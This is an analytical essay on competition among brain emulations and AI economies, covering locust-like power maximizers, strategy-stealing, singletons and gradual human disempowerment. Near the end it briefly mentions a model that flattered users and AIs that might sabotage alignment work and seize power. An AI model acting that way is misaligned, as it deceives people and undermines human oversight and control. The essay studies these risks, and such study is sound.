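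Carlsmith recommends coordination as a solution. If every colonist wants the resources for some purpose, all of them would prefer a slower race that uses up less of them, just as two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals. Getting everyone to keep such an agreement is hard, but nobody wants the waste, and he hopes better technology will make coordination easier.

An em who works eight hours a day instead of twelve must charge 50% more per hour to break even. If every clan agreed to an eight-hour day, prices would rise and everybody would gain four free hours. But a clan that cheated by working twelve hours could do the same work for a third less, so somebody would have to check that clans kept to the agreement.

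But an agreement to limit working hours would face opponents with money and a real grievance, because some people would lose even if nobody cheated. Ems who work fewer hours can't bid as much for computers, so the owners of the hardware, many of them biological humans, would collect less rent. Clans whose members don't care about having evenings off would give up sales for something they don't want.

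### Rivals who enjoy the race

Agreement fails completely against a rival who likes the race for its own sake. Carlsmith uses the word "locusts" for agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, though he later regretted the word and suggested "power maximizer". He contrasts them with a paperclip maximizer, a stock example in AI safety of a mind with a pointless goal. A paperclip maximizer would agree not to burn a galaxy for 1% more speed because it wants to turn that galaxy into paperclips, but a locust would have no reason to agree.

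No em would start out as a pure locust, since no person is one. But Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that some people alive today would upload, make many copies of themselves, and gladly give up leisure if that helped them multiply. Competition might then make their descendants more like locusts, because minds that value growth for its own sake and forget what it was for may have an advantage over minds that remember.

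Carlsmith admitted that his example is a little unfair, because he can pick the most awkward rival imaginable, and real competition might never produce it. But a rival much less extreme than a pure locust would be enough to cause trouble for ems. A clan that merely preferred a thousand more copies of itself to a thousand free evenings would be a poor partner in an agreement to limit working hours.

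### Working now and resting later

The obvious way to compete with a hard-working rival is to copy it. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which takes its name from a term in game theory, assumes that humans could do this with an AI that has bad goals. Whatever strategy the AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size would have an analogous strategy that gained them about as much "flexible influence". This is influence that they can later use for whatever they want. If the assumption holds, good values carry no built-in disadvantage, and people who start with 1% of the world's resources can expect to keep about 1%.

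Christiano told a commenter, Wei Dai, that he meant this as an assumption for the sake of argument. Dai thought it made more sense as something people should try to make true. Dai also warned against confusing the claim that good people can keep their influence with the stronger claim that the result will be good, since people may use their influence badly or too late.

To copy the strategy, the lawyer must work as long as the workaholics do, reinvest as they do, and take her evenings at the end. A subsistence wage leaves nothing to save, so she needs some wealth from early on, perhaps from the months when contract work still paid $100 an hour. Suppose reinvested wealth doubles every month, as Hanson expects the em economy to do. If she reinvests all her returns, she will keep up with a rival who starts with the same wealth and does the same. If she instead spends a tenth of her returns on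 evenings as she goes, she will have about 44% as much as the rival after one year and 19% after two.

Shulman defends this kind of patience on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012). He imagines a race between Locusts, who only want to expand, and Eudaimonians, who like to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast as possible until they reach the furthest reachable galaxies, and only then use what they have claimed. Their probes must carry an instruction to do so, but this adds very little to the load. By his estimate, when the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians might be a hundredth of a light-year behind.

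This works because the universe is expanding, which leaves only a limited number of galaxies within reach, so the race ends. If it could go on forever, even a tiny difference in speed would eventually decide it. Burning resources for speed also gains less as the unclaimed places run out, so the Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last of their resources. Hanson agreed in the comments that the plan could succeed, but said it takes "a lot of foresight and self-control". Hanson (2008) had discussed when colonists who have fallen too far behind the front should stop racing and use what they have.

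An em economy on Earth has no such finish line. As long as her rivals keep reinvesting, the lawyer's share will start to shrink whenever she chooses to stop. She may not mind, since she wants her evenings free and doesn't need to own the world. But if whatever follows the brief em era doesn't respect ems' property, she will have worked for nothing.

Her savings also have to be safe while she waits. Carlsmith worries about an arms race with rivals who love building weapons, which could use up her savings. People often tell him that defence will be easier than attack in space, and he is surprised at how sure they are. One commenter on the talk put the chance that defence will be easier at perhaps 80%, because an attacker has to cross enormous distances to reach a defender who arrived first. Ems in neighbouring buildings don't have that protection, so their property would depend on laws and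 on whoever can change them.

The lawyer must still want free evenings when the time comes, but years of working like a workaholic might have made her one. She could save a copy of herself at the start and load it at the end to enjoy the money, but her later self would own the money and would have to be willing to hand it over. Bostrom suggests a "safety pact", in which you give agents you trust the power to reverse changes to your mind if they judge that you would not have approved of the changes beforehand. An em could appoint a copy of herself to do this, but the copy must avoid drifting too, and the em has to pay to run it. A rival who doesn't care how he changes can spend that money on growth.

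Even if all of this works, she may lose what she wanted by copying the strategy. A paperclip maximizer can do anything that leads to more paperclips, but someone who thinks that lives should contain some leisure has to fill the world with lives that contain none, and a million copies might work so that one can rest. Carlsmith lists this among the ways the assumption can fail, because the winning strategy may involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny that only one side minds. Similarly, agents who refuse to lie or steal can't copy a rival's lies and thefts, and agents who want to protect frail biological humans have a weak point that others lack.

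One critic of Christiano's post thought the assumption so far from true that it was hardly worth discussing, because people argue with each other, follow laws and taboos, and have no clear idea of what they want. Clans of copies would quarrel less than nations do. The assumption looks reasonable for a united group that cares only about the final outcome. It looks much less reasonable for people who care how others live in the meantime, as most people who worry about the em world do.

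### Changing which minds succeed

If patience isn't enough, ems could try to change the competition itself. Bostrom sees only two ways to do this: stop the unwanted kinds of mind from arising, or arrange society so that the kinds we value are the ones that succeed. He calls the minds worth protecting "eudaemonic", meaning roughly that they are conscious and enjoy things for their own sake.

He thinks blocking can help only a little. Exact copying would not stop ems from changing as they learned, and preventing those changes might take a completely static society that banned experiments and self-improvement. Blocking would also come too late, because people who would gladly give up leisure to multiply are already alive, and it is hard to think of a practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. A narrow ban might still be worthwhile where the harm is clear and easy to prevent,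 such as a law against building powerful AIs that are hostile to human values.

He has more hope for changing which minds succeed. Societies already influence this, because laws, institutions and other people's attitudes partly determine who prospers. Joyless minds wouldn't have to be eliminated. Unfeeling robots that owned property could even leave eudaemonic minds better off, if they produced more than they took. The only dangerous ones are those that leave eudaemonic minds fewer ways to make a living.

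Banning the rental of mental modules, the practice behind his "Mindless Outsourcers" scenario, would protect whole minds at a high cost, so he prefers to tax the rentals and subsidize whole minds. In the earlier invented example, a module drafts contracts for $1 an hour and a whole em needs $5. A $2 tax on the module and a $2 subsidy for the em would bring both prices to $3. If each did half of the drafting, the tax would exactly pay for the subsidy, but society would use an average of $3 an hour in hardware and support for work that could have taken $1. Firms would still rent modules for jobs where the module's cost advantage was larger.

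Bostrom gives three reasons why a subsidy might be necessary even if people who value such lives are willing to pay for them. Their property may not be secure, since powerful thieves might take it through a coup or by getting governments to pass unfair laws. Nobody yet owns most of space, so even perfect enforcement of property rights on Earth would not stop the most efficient expanders from claiming it. The eudaemonic population might also change, and it would dwindle unless as many minds turned towards play as turned away from it.

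His remaining reason is that each person would leave others to pay. Suppose a million ems each gain a cent's worth of satisfaction from every dollar that a fund spends on keeping playful minds in existence. Each dollar then produces $10,000 of benefit, but the giver gets back only a cent's worth. So nobody would pay into the fund, even if everybody wanted it to exist.

A tax solves that problem within one country, but the country then uses more resources than its neighbours for the same contracts and grows more slowly. Selection among countries continues even after the tax has stopped selection among minds inside its borders. Leaders who foresaw this might abandon the policy before any rival had overtaken them, so foresight could make the loss happen sooner. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, which has no outside competitors, could control evolution in the long run.

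That conclusion is strongest if fast-growing powers can take what slow-growing ones own. If defence took few resources, a country with generous rules might last indefinitely as a small, pleasant part of a much larger economy. Bostrom would still count this as a disaster, but the country's people might reasonably disagree.

He also considers a world with no singleton, where property rights have broken down. Judging by ecology, the less efficient kind of mind would die out. But minds can form alliances, and these would probably not split neatly between minds that love life and minds that only work. If mind-scanning or control over motivation let minds commit permanently and verifiably to a side, each coalition would bid for the support of those that had not yet joined one. Some eudaemonic minds would get good terms from the side that eventually won, and the permanent commitments would guarantee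 their safety.

Ems could probably check such promises better than we can, by testing saved copies. But their terms would depend on what they had to offer, so those who wanted free time would do best to bargain while they were still rich. Bostrom regards war between alliances as a wasteful and risky way to reach an outcome that we could reach directly, since the winning alliance would itself be a kind of singleton. The war would also kill people, possibly everyone.

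### The dangers of control

A singleton could be a moral code instead of a world government. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, requires only that a single decision-making agency can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxes. A moral code could do this if enough agents followed it and treated fellow followers better. For example, clans might refuse to trade with any clan whose members have no free time. Once most customers followed this rule, even a clan of workaholics would profit from taking evenings off. Enforcing the code would need reliable monitoring, which might be difficult for any singleton beyond Earth. Overcoming Bias' *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* predicts a long struggle between a strong world government that blocks expansion and rebels who try to get past it.

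The worst risk is that the singleton itself turns out badly. Bostrom notes that when a country stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it, and its reformers can point to places that do better. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, so he suggests that a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. He still thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually.

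Carlsmith is more uneasy about central control. He compares those who would stop rivals from arising to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. People who argue for central control tend to picture the version they would design, but the version they get may be totalitarian or merely incompetent. It could also keep newcomers out, like an old guild, while learning and discovery end. He isn't sure that control is possible either, because selection happens at many levels at once, including among the offices and factions of whoever is in charge.

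How much of that risk is worth taking depends on how bad an uncontrolled world would be, and Carlsmith thinks people may exaggerate this. Even locusts would have to build spaceships and outwit each other, so they would be intelligent and keep learning. If any mind that can model itself and reflect on its own thoughts is conscious, their world would contain a lot of consciousness. It might also be varied, with new strategies constantly replacing old ones. He is less hopeful about kindness, since creatures that cooperate with their equals are often not nice to the weak. He concludes that unlimited competition has a real chance of being terrible, and that the best futures would probably need a good deal of control over it, at least when power maximizers are involved.

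For an em economy, this suggests starting with the narrowest limits that would work. A rule against designing minds that want nothing but growth interferes with far fewer lives than a rule about how everyone spends their free time. But if ordinary workaholics are enough to drive out leisure, the narrow rule will not preserve it, and the wider rule needs much closer surveillance.

### Whether values ever settle

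Both the patient saver and the singleton rely on minds that can decide what they value and then keep it fixed. One essayist argues that competition may go on shaping values forever, but gives the opposite view at least a 30% chance. A mind that insists on successors who share its values has to check each new design and refuse any improvement it can't check, while a mind that is content with almost any successor can adopt the improvement immediately. This advantage would matter most when designs were changing quickly, because the least predictable improvements might also be the largest.

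People already make this choice on a small scale. Some donate money while they are young because they fear they will stop wanting to, and some religious believers avoid ideas that might weaken their faith. Reckless growth has also sometimes turned out well. Countries founded colonies that later broke away, and several of those colonies became powerful and kept much of their founders' culture.

Competition also favours faithful copying, since a mind that copies itself more faithfully will have more descendants that resemble it. The essayist therefore expects competition to favour some intermediate amount of change, which would vary with the circumstances. A singleton would not necessarily escape these pressures, because it would still contain competing parts. If it suppressed all competition among them, it might decay until something replaced it.

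If this is right, no em clan could guarantee that its descendants will want evenings off, however early it saw the danger. But fanatics would have just as much trouble preserving their values, and a mind obsessed with one product would be unlikely to dominate forever. The essayist guesses that a future run by whatever this competition produced would be about a tenth as good as one in which humans stayed in control.

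The essayist advises worrying less about fixing values and more about choosing good successors. The main example is ems, which would share human values by definition. That is true of the first ems, but by the essayist's own argument, competition would keep changing later ones. It might not erase everything they started with, though, since the result of a long competition can depend on where it began. We still have traits inherited from animals that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since.

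## What the emulation case shows about an AI economy

People need enough power to choose good successors. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose that power without any machine seizing it. In what they call gradual disempowerment, AI replaces human participation in the economy, culture and the state, and human influence over all three shrinks until nobody can restore it.

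Kulveit condensed the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*. He thinks that, to the extent that our civilization is good for people, this is mostly because economies, states and cultures can't run without them. Once human thinking stops being useful, we should expect all three to serve people less well. Ems are a good test of this because an em economy would run almost entirely on human minds, so if usefulness protects people, ems should be safe.

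### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues separate the influence people exert on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, from the influence they have without trying. A mill owner who cares only about profit still has to pay enough for workers to turn up and keep them well enough to work. If machines can do the job, neglecting people no longer hurts an owner's business, and continuing to pay them puts the owner at a competitive disadvantage. People then lose their wages, and later their part in running firms, because waiting for a person's decision slows a firm down. They also lose much of their influence as customers, since they can't buy much without an income.

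Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A religion that told its followers to stop eating would soon have no followers. AI systems that write and argue with one another could keep such an idea going without any human believers.

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that liberal democracy was a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces labour would also make those already in power more effective and harder to dislodge.

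*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future to rentier states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which get most of their revenue from oil and so have less reason to look after their citizens. It claims that most people in these countries live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend a lot of oil money on citizens who have very little say in how they are ruled. So the comparison works better as a warning about losing political influence than about poverty.

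Losses in one system can cause losses in the others. A company that no longer needs workers can use its profits to influence politicians and public opinion, and the resulting laws may make it richer still.

### The case that some people would stay in charge

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson agrees that most people could lose their influence this way but doubts that everyone would. He asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete so hard that they lost control themselves, especially with truthful AI advisers to warn them. He thinks the disempowerment of all humans, if AIs reliably do what their users want, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AIs that don't reliably do what their users want.

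He is also less worried about culture. He argues that even if AIs produce nearly everything we read and watch, people with money decide what sells. Those who let AI content exploit them will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who are flourishing. This assumes that people know what is good for them before they start watching, but much of what we want comes from the culture around us.

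Defenders of the argument reply that the people at the top often serve their institutions more than they direct them. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends the money. However, the way English kings lost their power looks at least as much like a takeover as a gradual decline, since one was executed after losing a civil war and another fled the country.

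One defender imagines two teams of people and AIs, of which only the more powerful will survive the week. The first team tells its AI to make it as powerful as possible. The second makes the same request but requires that its people stay in charge. The first team wins, and its people are no longer in charge. A critic asks why the weaker team has to disappear. If it can survive as a smaller power, its people keep control of something. Whether it can survive depends on how easily strong powers can take what weaker ones own.

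### Useful minds that anyone can replace

In an em economy, human minds would write the contracts, run the firms and staff the armies. Every institution would need human minds but no particular one, so being needed would give each mind less bargaining power.

Suppose a firm's contract department earns $1,000 an hour. If its human lawyers walk out and it takes 500 working hours to replace them, the walkout costs $500,000, so the firm has a good reason to treat them well. If the lawyers are ems whose work is equally valuable, but the firm can load replacements from a file in one minute, the walkout costs about $17.

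A clan that controlled its own files could refuse to supply the replacements. The firm would turn to the next-best clan, which would be nearly as productive, so even a strike by the whole clan could win little. All the clans striking together could stop the economy, and a thousand clans is few enough for their leaders to meet. But a single capable clan that broke the strike could make enough copies to fill every vacancy.

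Being hard to replace isn't enough to protect people either, if somebody else controls their labour. Slaves in the American South were scarce enough to sell for high prices, but the money went to the sellers. Kulveit and colleagues are right that losing our usefulness is dangerous, but usefulness seems to protect people only when they are hard to replace and free to refuse work.

Duvenaud's account of democracy runs into the same problem. A country that needs 100,000 accountants has to educate many children, some of whom will later demand a vote. An em government could train one accountant and make copies. It could also fill its army with copies of one loyal soldier, as Shulman imagined. It would depend entirely on human minds but have little need for a large, educated public whose cooperation it had to win.

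The need for ems would still protect whatever makes them productive. Employers would keep providing pleasant virtual offices, and would let workers rest when they couldn't replace a tired worker with a fresh copy. Em culture would also have to suit human minds, because its audience, the ems, would have them. Biological humans would find it harder to follow, because ems running at a thousand times human speed would live through more than 400 years in five months of our time, roughly the time between Shakespeare and us.

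This matters for proposals to keep people involved in AI's work. If a company needs a human signature on each decision but almost anybody can sign, the signer has a job but very little power.

### Owners who do not work

Biological humans in the em economy would not even have that job. Caplan calls them "true rentiers" on Econlib, meaning that they would live entirely on what they own, and he was surprised at how little Hanson wrote about them. Hanson explains, in a passage Caplan quotes in another Econlib post, that "very little happens to biological humans during the em era". Caplan disagreed because they would become rich so suddenly.

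Davidson doubts, for a similar reason, that humans would lose their economic power. If AIs earn no wages, all income comes from capital, which humans own. If AIs do earn wages, people can quickly build more computers to run more AIs, so pay may fall to subsistence. If pay stays high anyway, humans can tax more than half of it. Hanson's forecast fits the second case, since an em on subsistence wages pays nearly all its earnings to whoever owns its hardware and supplies its energy.

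Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, thinks that owning capital would not be enough to keep humans in power, even in a peaceful world that respects property. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the land and controlled politics, so they seemed ideally placed to own the factories and railways too. Within 100 to 200 years, they were at best a minor force. Much of the growth came from new kinds of business, often built up from a small loan, which mostly made their founders rich.

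He expects the same to happen to humans, partly because investors can't buy a share of every new company, and many of the best ones don't need much outside money. Investors also can't charge each new business exactly what their capital is worth to it, because they don't know how much it will earn. A landlord who had watched a field for decades knew what it could yield and could set the rent to take nearly all of the surplus, but he didn't know what a factory there would earn. Managers also know far more about a company than its shareholders do. Humans might therefore lose practical control of an AI economy long before they lost most of the shares.

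A simplified version of his arithmetic shows how fast this could happen. Suppose the economy doubles every month, as Hanson expects for ems, and newcomers capture half of the growth on the original owners' capital. The owners' wealth then grows by half each month. After a year, they are about 130 times richer but own only about 3% of the economy. After two years, they own about 0.1%. If newcomers captured only 1% of the growth, the original owners would still own 94% after one year and a little over half after ten. Millidge guesses that existing owners capture less than half of the value today, so the first case is closer to his view. He also thinks that nearly everyone might live in great abundance while humanity's share shrinks towards zero.

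A reader of the LessWrong version of his essay objected that aristocrats were individuals, not a single class defending its power. Many gained from industry, and some became industrialists. The objection is fair, and it makes the average investor's future look better. But a landowner who built a factory could run it as well as anyone, while people who invested in firms run by faster and cleverer minds would receive dividends without being able to help run them.

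*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on Philip Trammell's blog, predicts nearly the opposite. Historically, when the rich saved more, each new machine earned less because there were only so many workers to use it, and wages rose. If machines can do all the work, extra machines stay useful, and nothing in the market stops the rich from pulling further ahead. Almost everything would eventually belong to those who were wealthiest at the transition, or to their heirs, and particularly to those who saved the most. New founders have disrupted old fortunes in the past, but the essay predicts that this will stop when the founders are themselves machines that somebody owns and can leave to their children.

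Millidge and the essay therefore differ mainly on who owns the newcomers. Millidge imagines independent AIs that build up their own capital. Ems would make his version more likely, because they are people in every way that affects bargaining and would want pay, savings and legal rights. Hanson expects successful clans to accumulate capital. If founders were ems, they would receive much of the growth unless the law let someone else own them.

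Even if humans as a group kept their wealth, most individuals might have little. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. *Capital in the 22nd Century* puts it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. Poorer households with some wealth usually hold it in a house, which would earn little in an automated economy. These groups could have the comfortable retirement Hanson describes only if other people were generous enough to provide it.

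It also depends on the rich being able to keep what they own. Hanson points out that we don't kill retirees and take their property, partly because that would threaten the legal and financial system everybody relies on, and partly because we have social ties to them. He admits that ems would not expect to become human, as we expect to grow old, but notes that retired ems would be similarly vulnerable. That gives ems some reason to respect retirees' property in general, though they could write a law that protected only their own retirees. Ems' social ties to humans would weaken quickly, because ems would live much faster than we do. Reason's reviewer expects resources to flow towards firms that ems control, and suggests that humans might keep their economy only because it was too small to be worth buying.

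### Is selection too strong, or too weak?

Most of these arguments treat strong competition as the threat to human values, but Hanson now worries more about weak competition. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that our norms have been changing quickly with too little selection to weed out harmful changes, and he calls this cultural drift.

Hanson's history begins with foragers. He thinks that, despite their norms of sharing, they evolved mostly through covert competition, by learning to look cooperative while plotting with allies. Later, war drove most cultural change, and then capitalism did. Hanson calls the norms "good" and the forces that kept overcoming them "evil", using quotation marks for both words. From around 1900, nations began to control capitalism, and since the Second World War, fast cultural change led by activists has limited both. He thinks that norms outside capitalism's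 reach have probably drifted towards ones that a society can't sustain. Insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, might eventually replace our society.

In Price equation terms, Bostrom and Alexander fear selection, while Hanson fears changes in transmission that selection is too weak to correct. Both fears could be justified, since a society could drift for a century and then face competition strong enough to remove whatever it still valued.

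In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that AI or ems might fix cultural drift. Most people don't want capitalism to control more of human life, but they seem more willing to let it control AIs. Competition among firms could then keep AI cultures from drifting. He thinks this could fail if people grow so fond of AIs that they protect them from the market, or so afraid of them that they require AIs to follow human culture. That requirement is what many people mean by aligning AI, so Hanson regards a common safety proposal as an obstacle.

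One reader asked why we would want more adaptive AI cultures when the obvious adaptation is to cut humans out. The reader also pointed out that spreading a culture, keeping its members alive and making a profit can conflict. Modern capitalist countries, for example, have very low birth rates. This objection is strong because, if capitalism helped to cause the falling birth rates, giving it control of AI might preserve a civilization but not the people in it.

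Hanson hopes to save some unusual features of our civilization, such as open inquiry, by combining them with habits that help a society last. That may work for open inquiry, which produces useful inventions, but it is less promising for leisure, such as a free evening with friends.

Hanson's proposal also depends on who owns the AIs. As long as people have most of the money, firms whose AIs mistreat customers will lose business, and competition will favour AI cultures that people can live with. If Millidge is right and the money moves to the AIs, firms will increasingly sell to one another, as in Alexander's battery story, and competition will favour whatever suits those buyers. Hanson's cure for drift therefore works only if Davidson is right about capital. Like Hanson, Kulveit thinks that harmful ideas used to die out with the people who held them and that cultures need correction, but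 he would not expect competition among AIs to correct them in our favour.

### From ems to AIs

An em is software that has a real person's memories, conscience and friendships. If competition would remove those traits, or leave them in place without protecting anyone, then there is no more reason to think that an AI that learned some human habits from text would stay humane. Anyone who trusts AI because it seems human has to explain why a less complete copy of a person would do better than an em.

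That is a good answer to the claim that being human-like makes an AI safe, but a weaker one to people who want AI to be better than human. An em's employer has to start with an existing person, while developers can aim for an AI that is more patient and honest than anyone alive. The em case doesn't show that this would fail. But developers could also aim for an AI that is more persuasive and less scrupulous than any living person, if that sells.

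Retraining could also reverse drift. A developer might adjust an AI's values and keep its skills, which a clan can't do by restoring an earlier copy. Whether this works depends on how far values can be separated from skills, which Hanson questioned in Shulman's plan for loyal clans. When OpenAI's model began flattering people, the company fell back on restoring the previous version, much as a clan would. Retraining can change values much faster than selection, whether it causes drift or corrects it. Selection might take months to make a rare trait common, whereas OpenAI released its faulty update over two days.

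AIs also don't need to own anything or support themselves. Davidson sees no competitive reason for them to hold property, since a person can tell an AI to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and keep the profits. That would prevent much of the leakage that worries Millidge. The AI also wouldn't need to want to survive, whereas an em competes partly because it wants to go on living.

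An em's wishes limit competition, because a lawyer who wants her copies to have decent lives can hold out for more pay, at least until a less demanding rival appears. With AIs, the owner decides, and will run another copy as long as it earns more than it costs. The AIs are unpaid, so there are no wages to fall to subsistence. This avoids the misery of an em workforce if AIs have no feelings, but if they do, they have even less protection than ems.

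The law might give AIs property anyway. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, defends a plan for AI-run corporations called "A-corps". Against the objection that these would speed up disempowerment, it argues that the returns from automation have to go somewhere and would otherwise probably go to a few AI companies. It adds that humans will still be able to vote and regulate AI. But voting might not protect people for long if, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, politicians come to depend on AI for revenue and advice.

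Human owners and customers won't necessarily select humane AIs. Caplan points out that humans would initially control the selection of ems too, deciding which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in, yet he expects most ems to be slaves in all but name. Selection by people is also only as good as their judgment, and both ChatGPT's users and the simulated shoppers rewarded things they should not have wanted.

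The owners are also subject to selection. After criticizing the disempowerment argument, Davidson tried to build the best version of it he could. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of firms that adapt their models for customers. People who hand more of their affairs to slightly misaligned AIs get ahead of those who don't, although humanity as a whole loses resources to projects that no human values. The people who get ahead then adopt beliefs that justify their choices, for example that it's fine for an AI to spend its earnings on paperclips. Those who see the problem start fewer AI companies, and some change their minds after joining one, so the cautious become a shrinking minority without anyone forcing them out.

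This is the em argument applied to biological humans. An economy that rewards careless investors would change the investors, much as investors who choose among ems would change the workforce. Human dispositions would then fail among the owners, where people had hoped they would be safest. Davidson found this version more convincing than he expected, but only plausible. He thinks the middling degree of misalignment it requires may not last, since millions of AIs could be working on alignment at more than 100 times human speed. They might soon fix the problem or sabotage the work, and sabotage would make this the more familiar scenario in which AI seizes power.

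### What a forecast without strong institutions can show

Hanson's forecast leaves out most laws and treaties, so it can be used to test whether human dispositions are enough by themselves to preserve human values. If his economics is right, they aren't enough when copying is cheap and anyone can enter the market. The forecast can't show that regulation is hopeless, or that dispositions would fail when combined with strong institutions, because it assumes there are no strong institutions.

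Muir's hens are better evidence on this point. Far fewer died after he changed the rule for choosing which hens to breed, and he did not need to start with gentler birds. But unlike hens, minds in an AI economy might lobby to change the rules by which they are selected.

The timing of any rules matters a great deal. *Token Taxes* recommends taxing AI use before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. *Capital in the 22nd Century* concludes that a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich become unusually generous. Davidson would put off work on gradual disempowerment, because we will understand the problem better as it develops and will have AI to help us. This is sensible if the change takes decades, but in an economy that doubled every month, a government elected for four years would face 48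 doublings before the next election.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks scenarios like Kulveit's are too quick to assume that society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. They include plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse and none that slows it down. But people act on what they expect to happen, as when a rumour that a bank will fail makes it fail. Jedlička therefore thinks fear of advanced AI could disrupt society before the AI itself does, and calls this disruption a "social singularity". The result could be strict limits on AI, violent conflict, or one followed by the other.

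Jedlička explains why none of this is inevitable with an image from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Cheap copying makes this less reassuring, because a few lawyers willing to be copied are enough to lower the wage for all the others. Everyone else can refuse and still have to live with the consequences, unless they can also agree to stop the copying.
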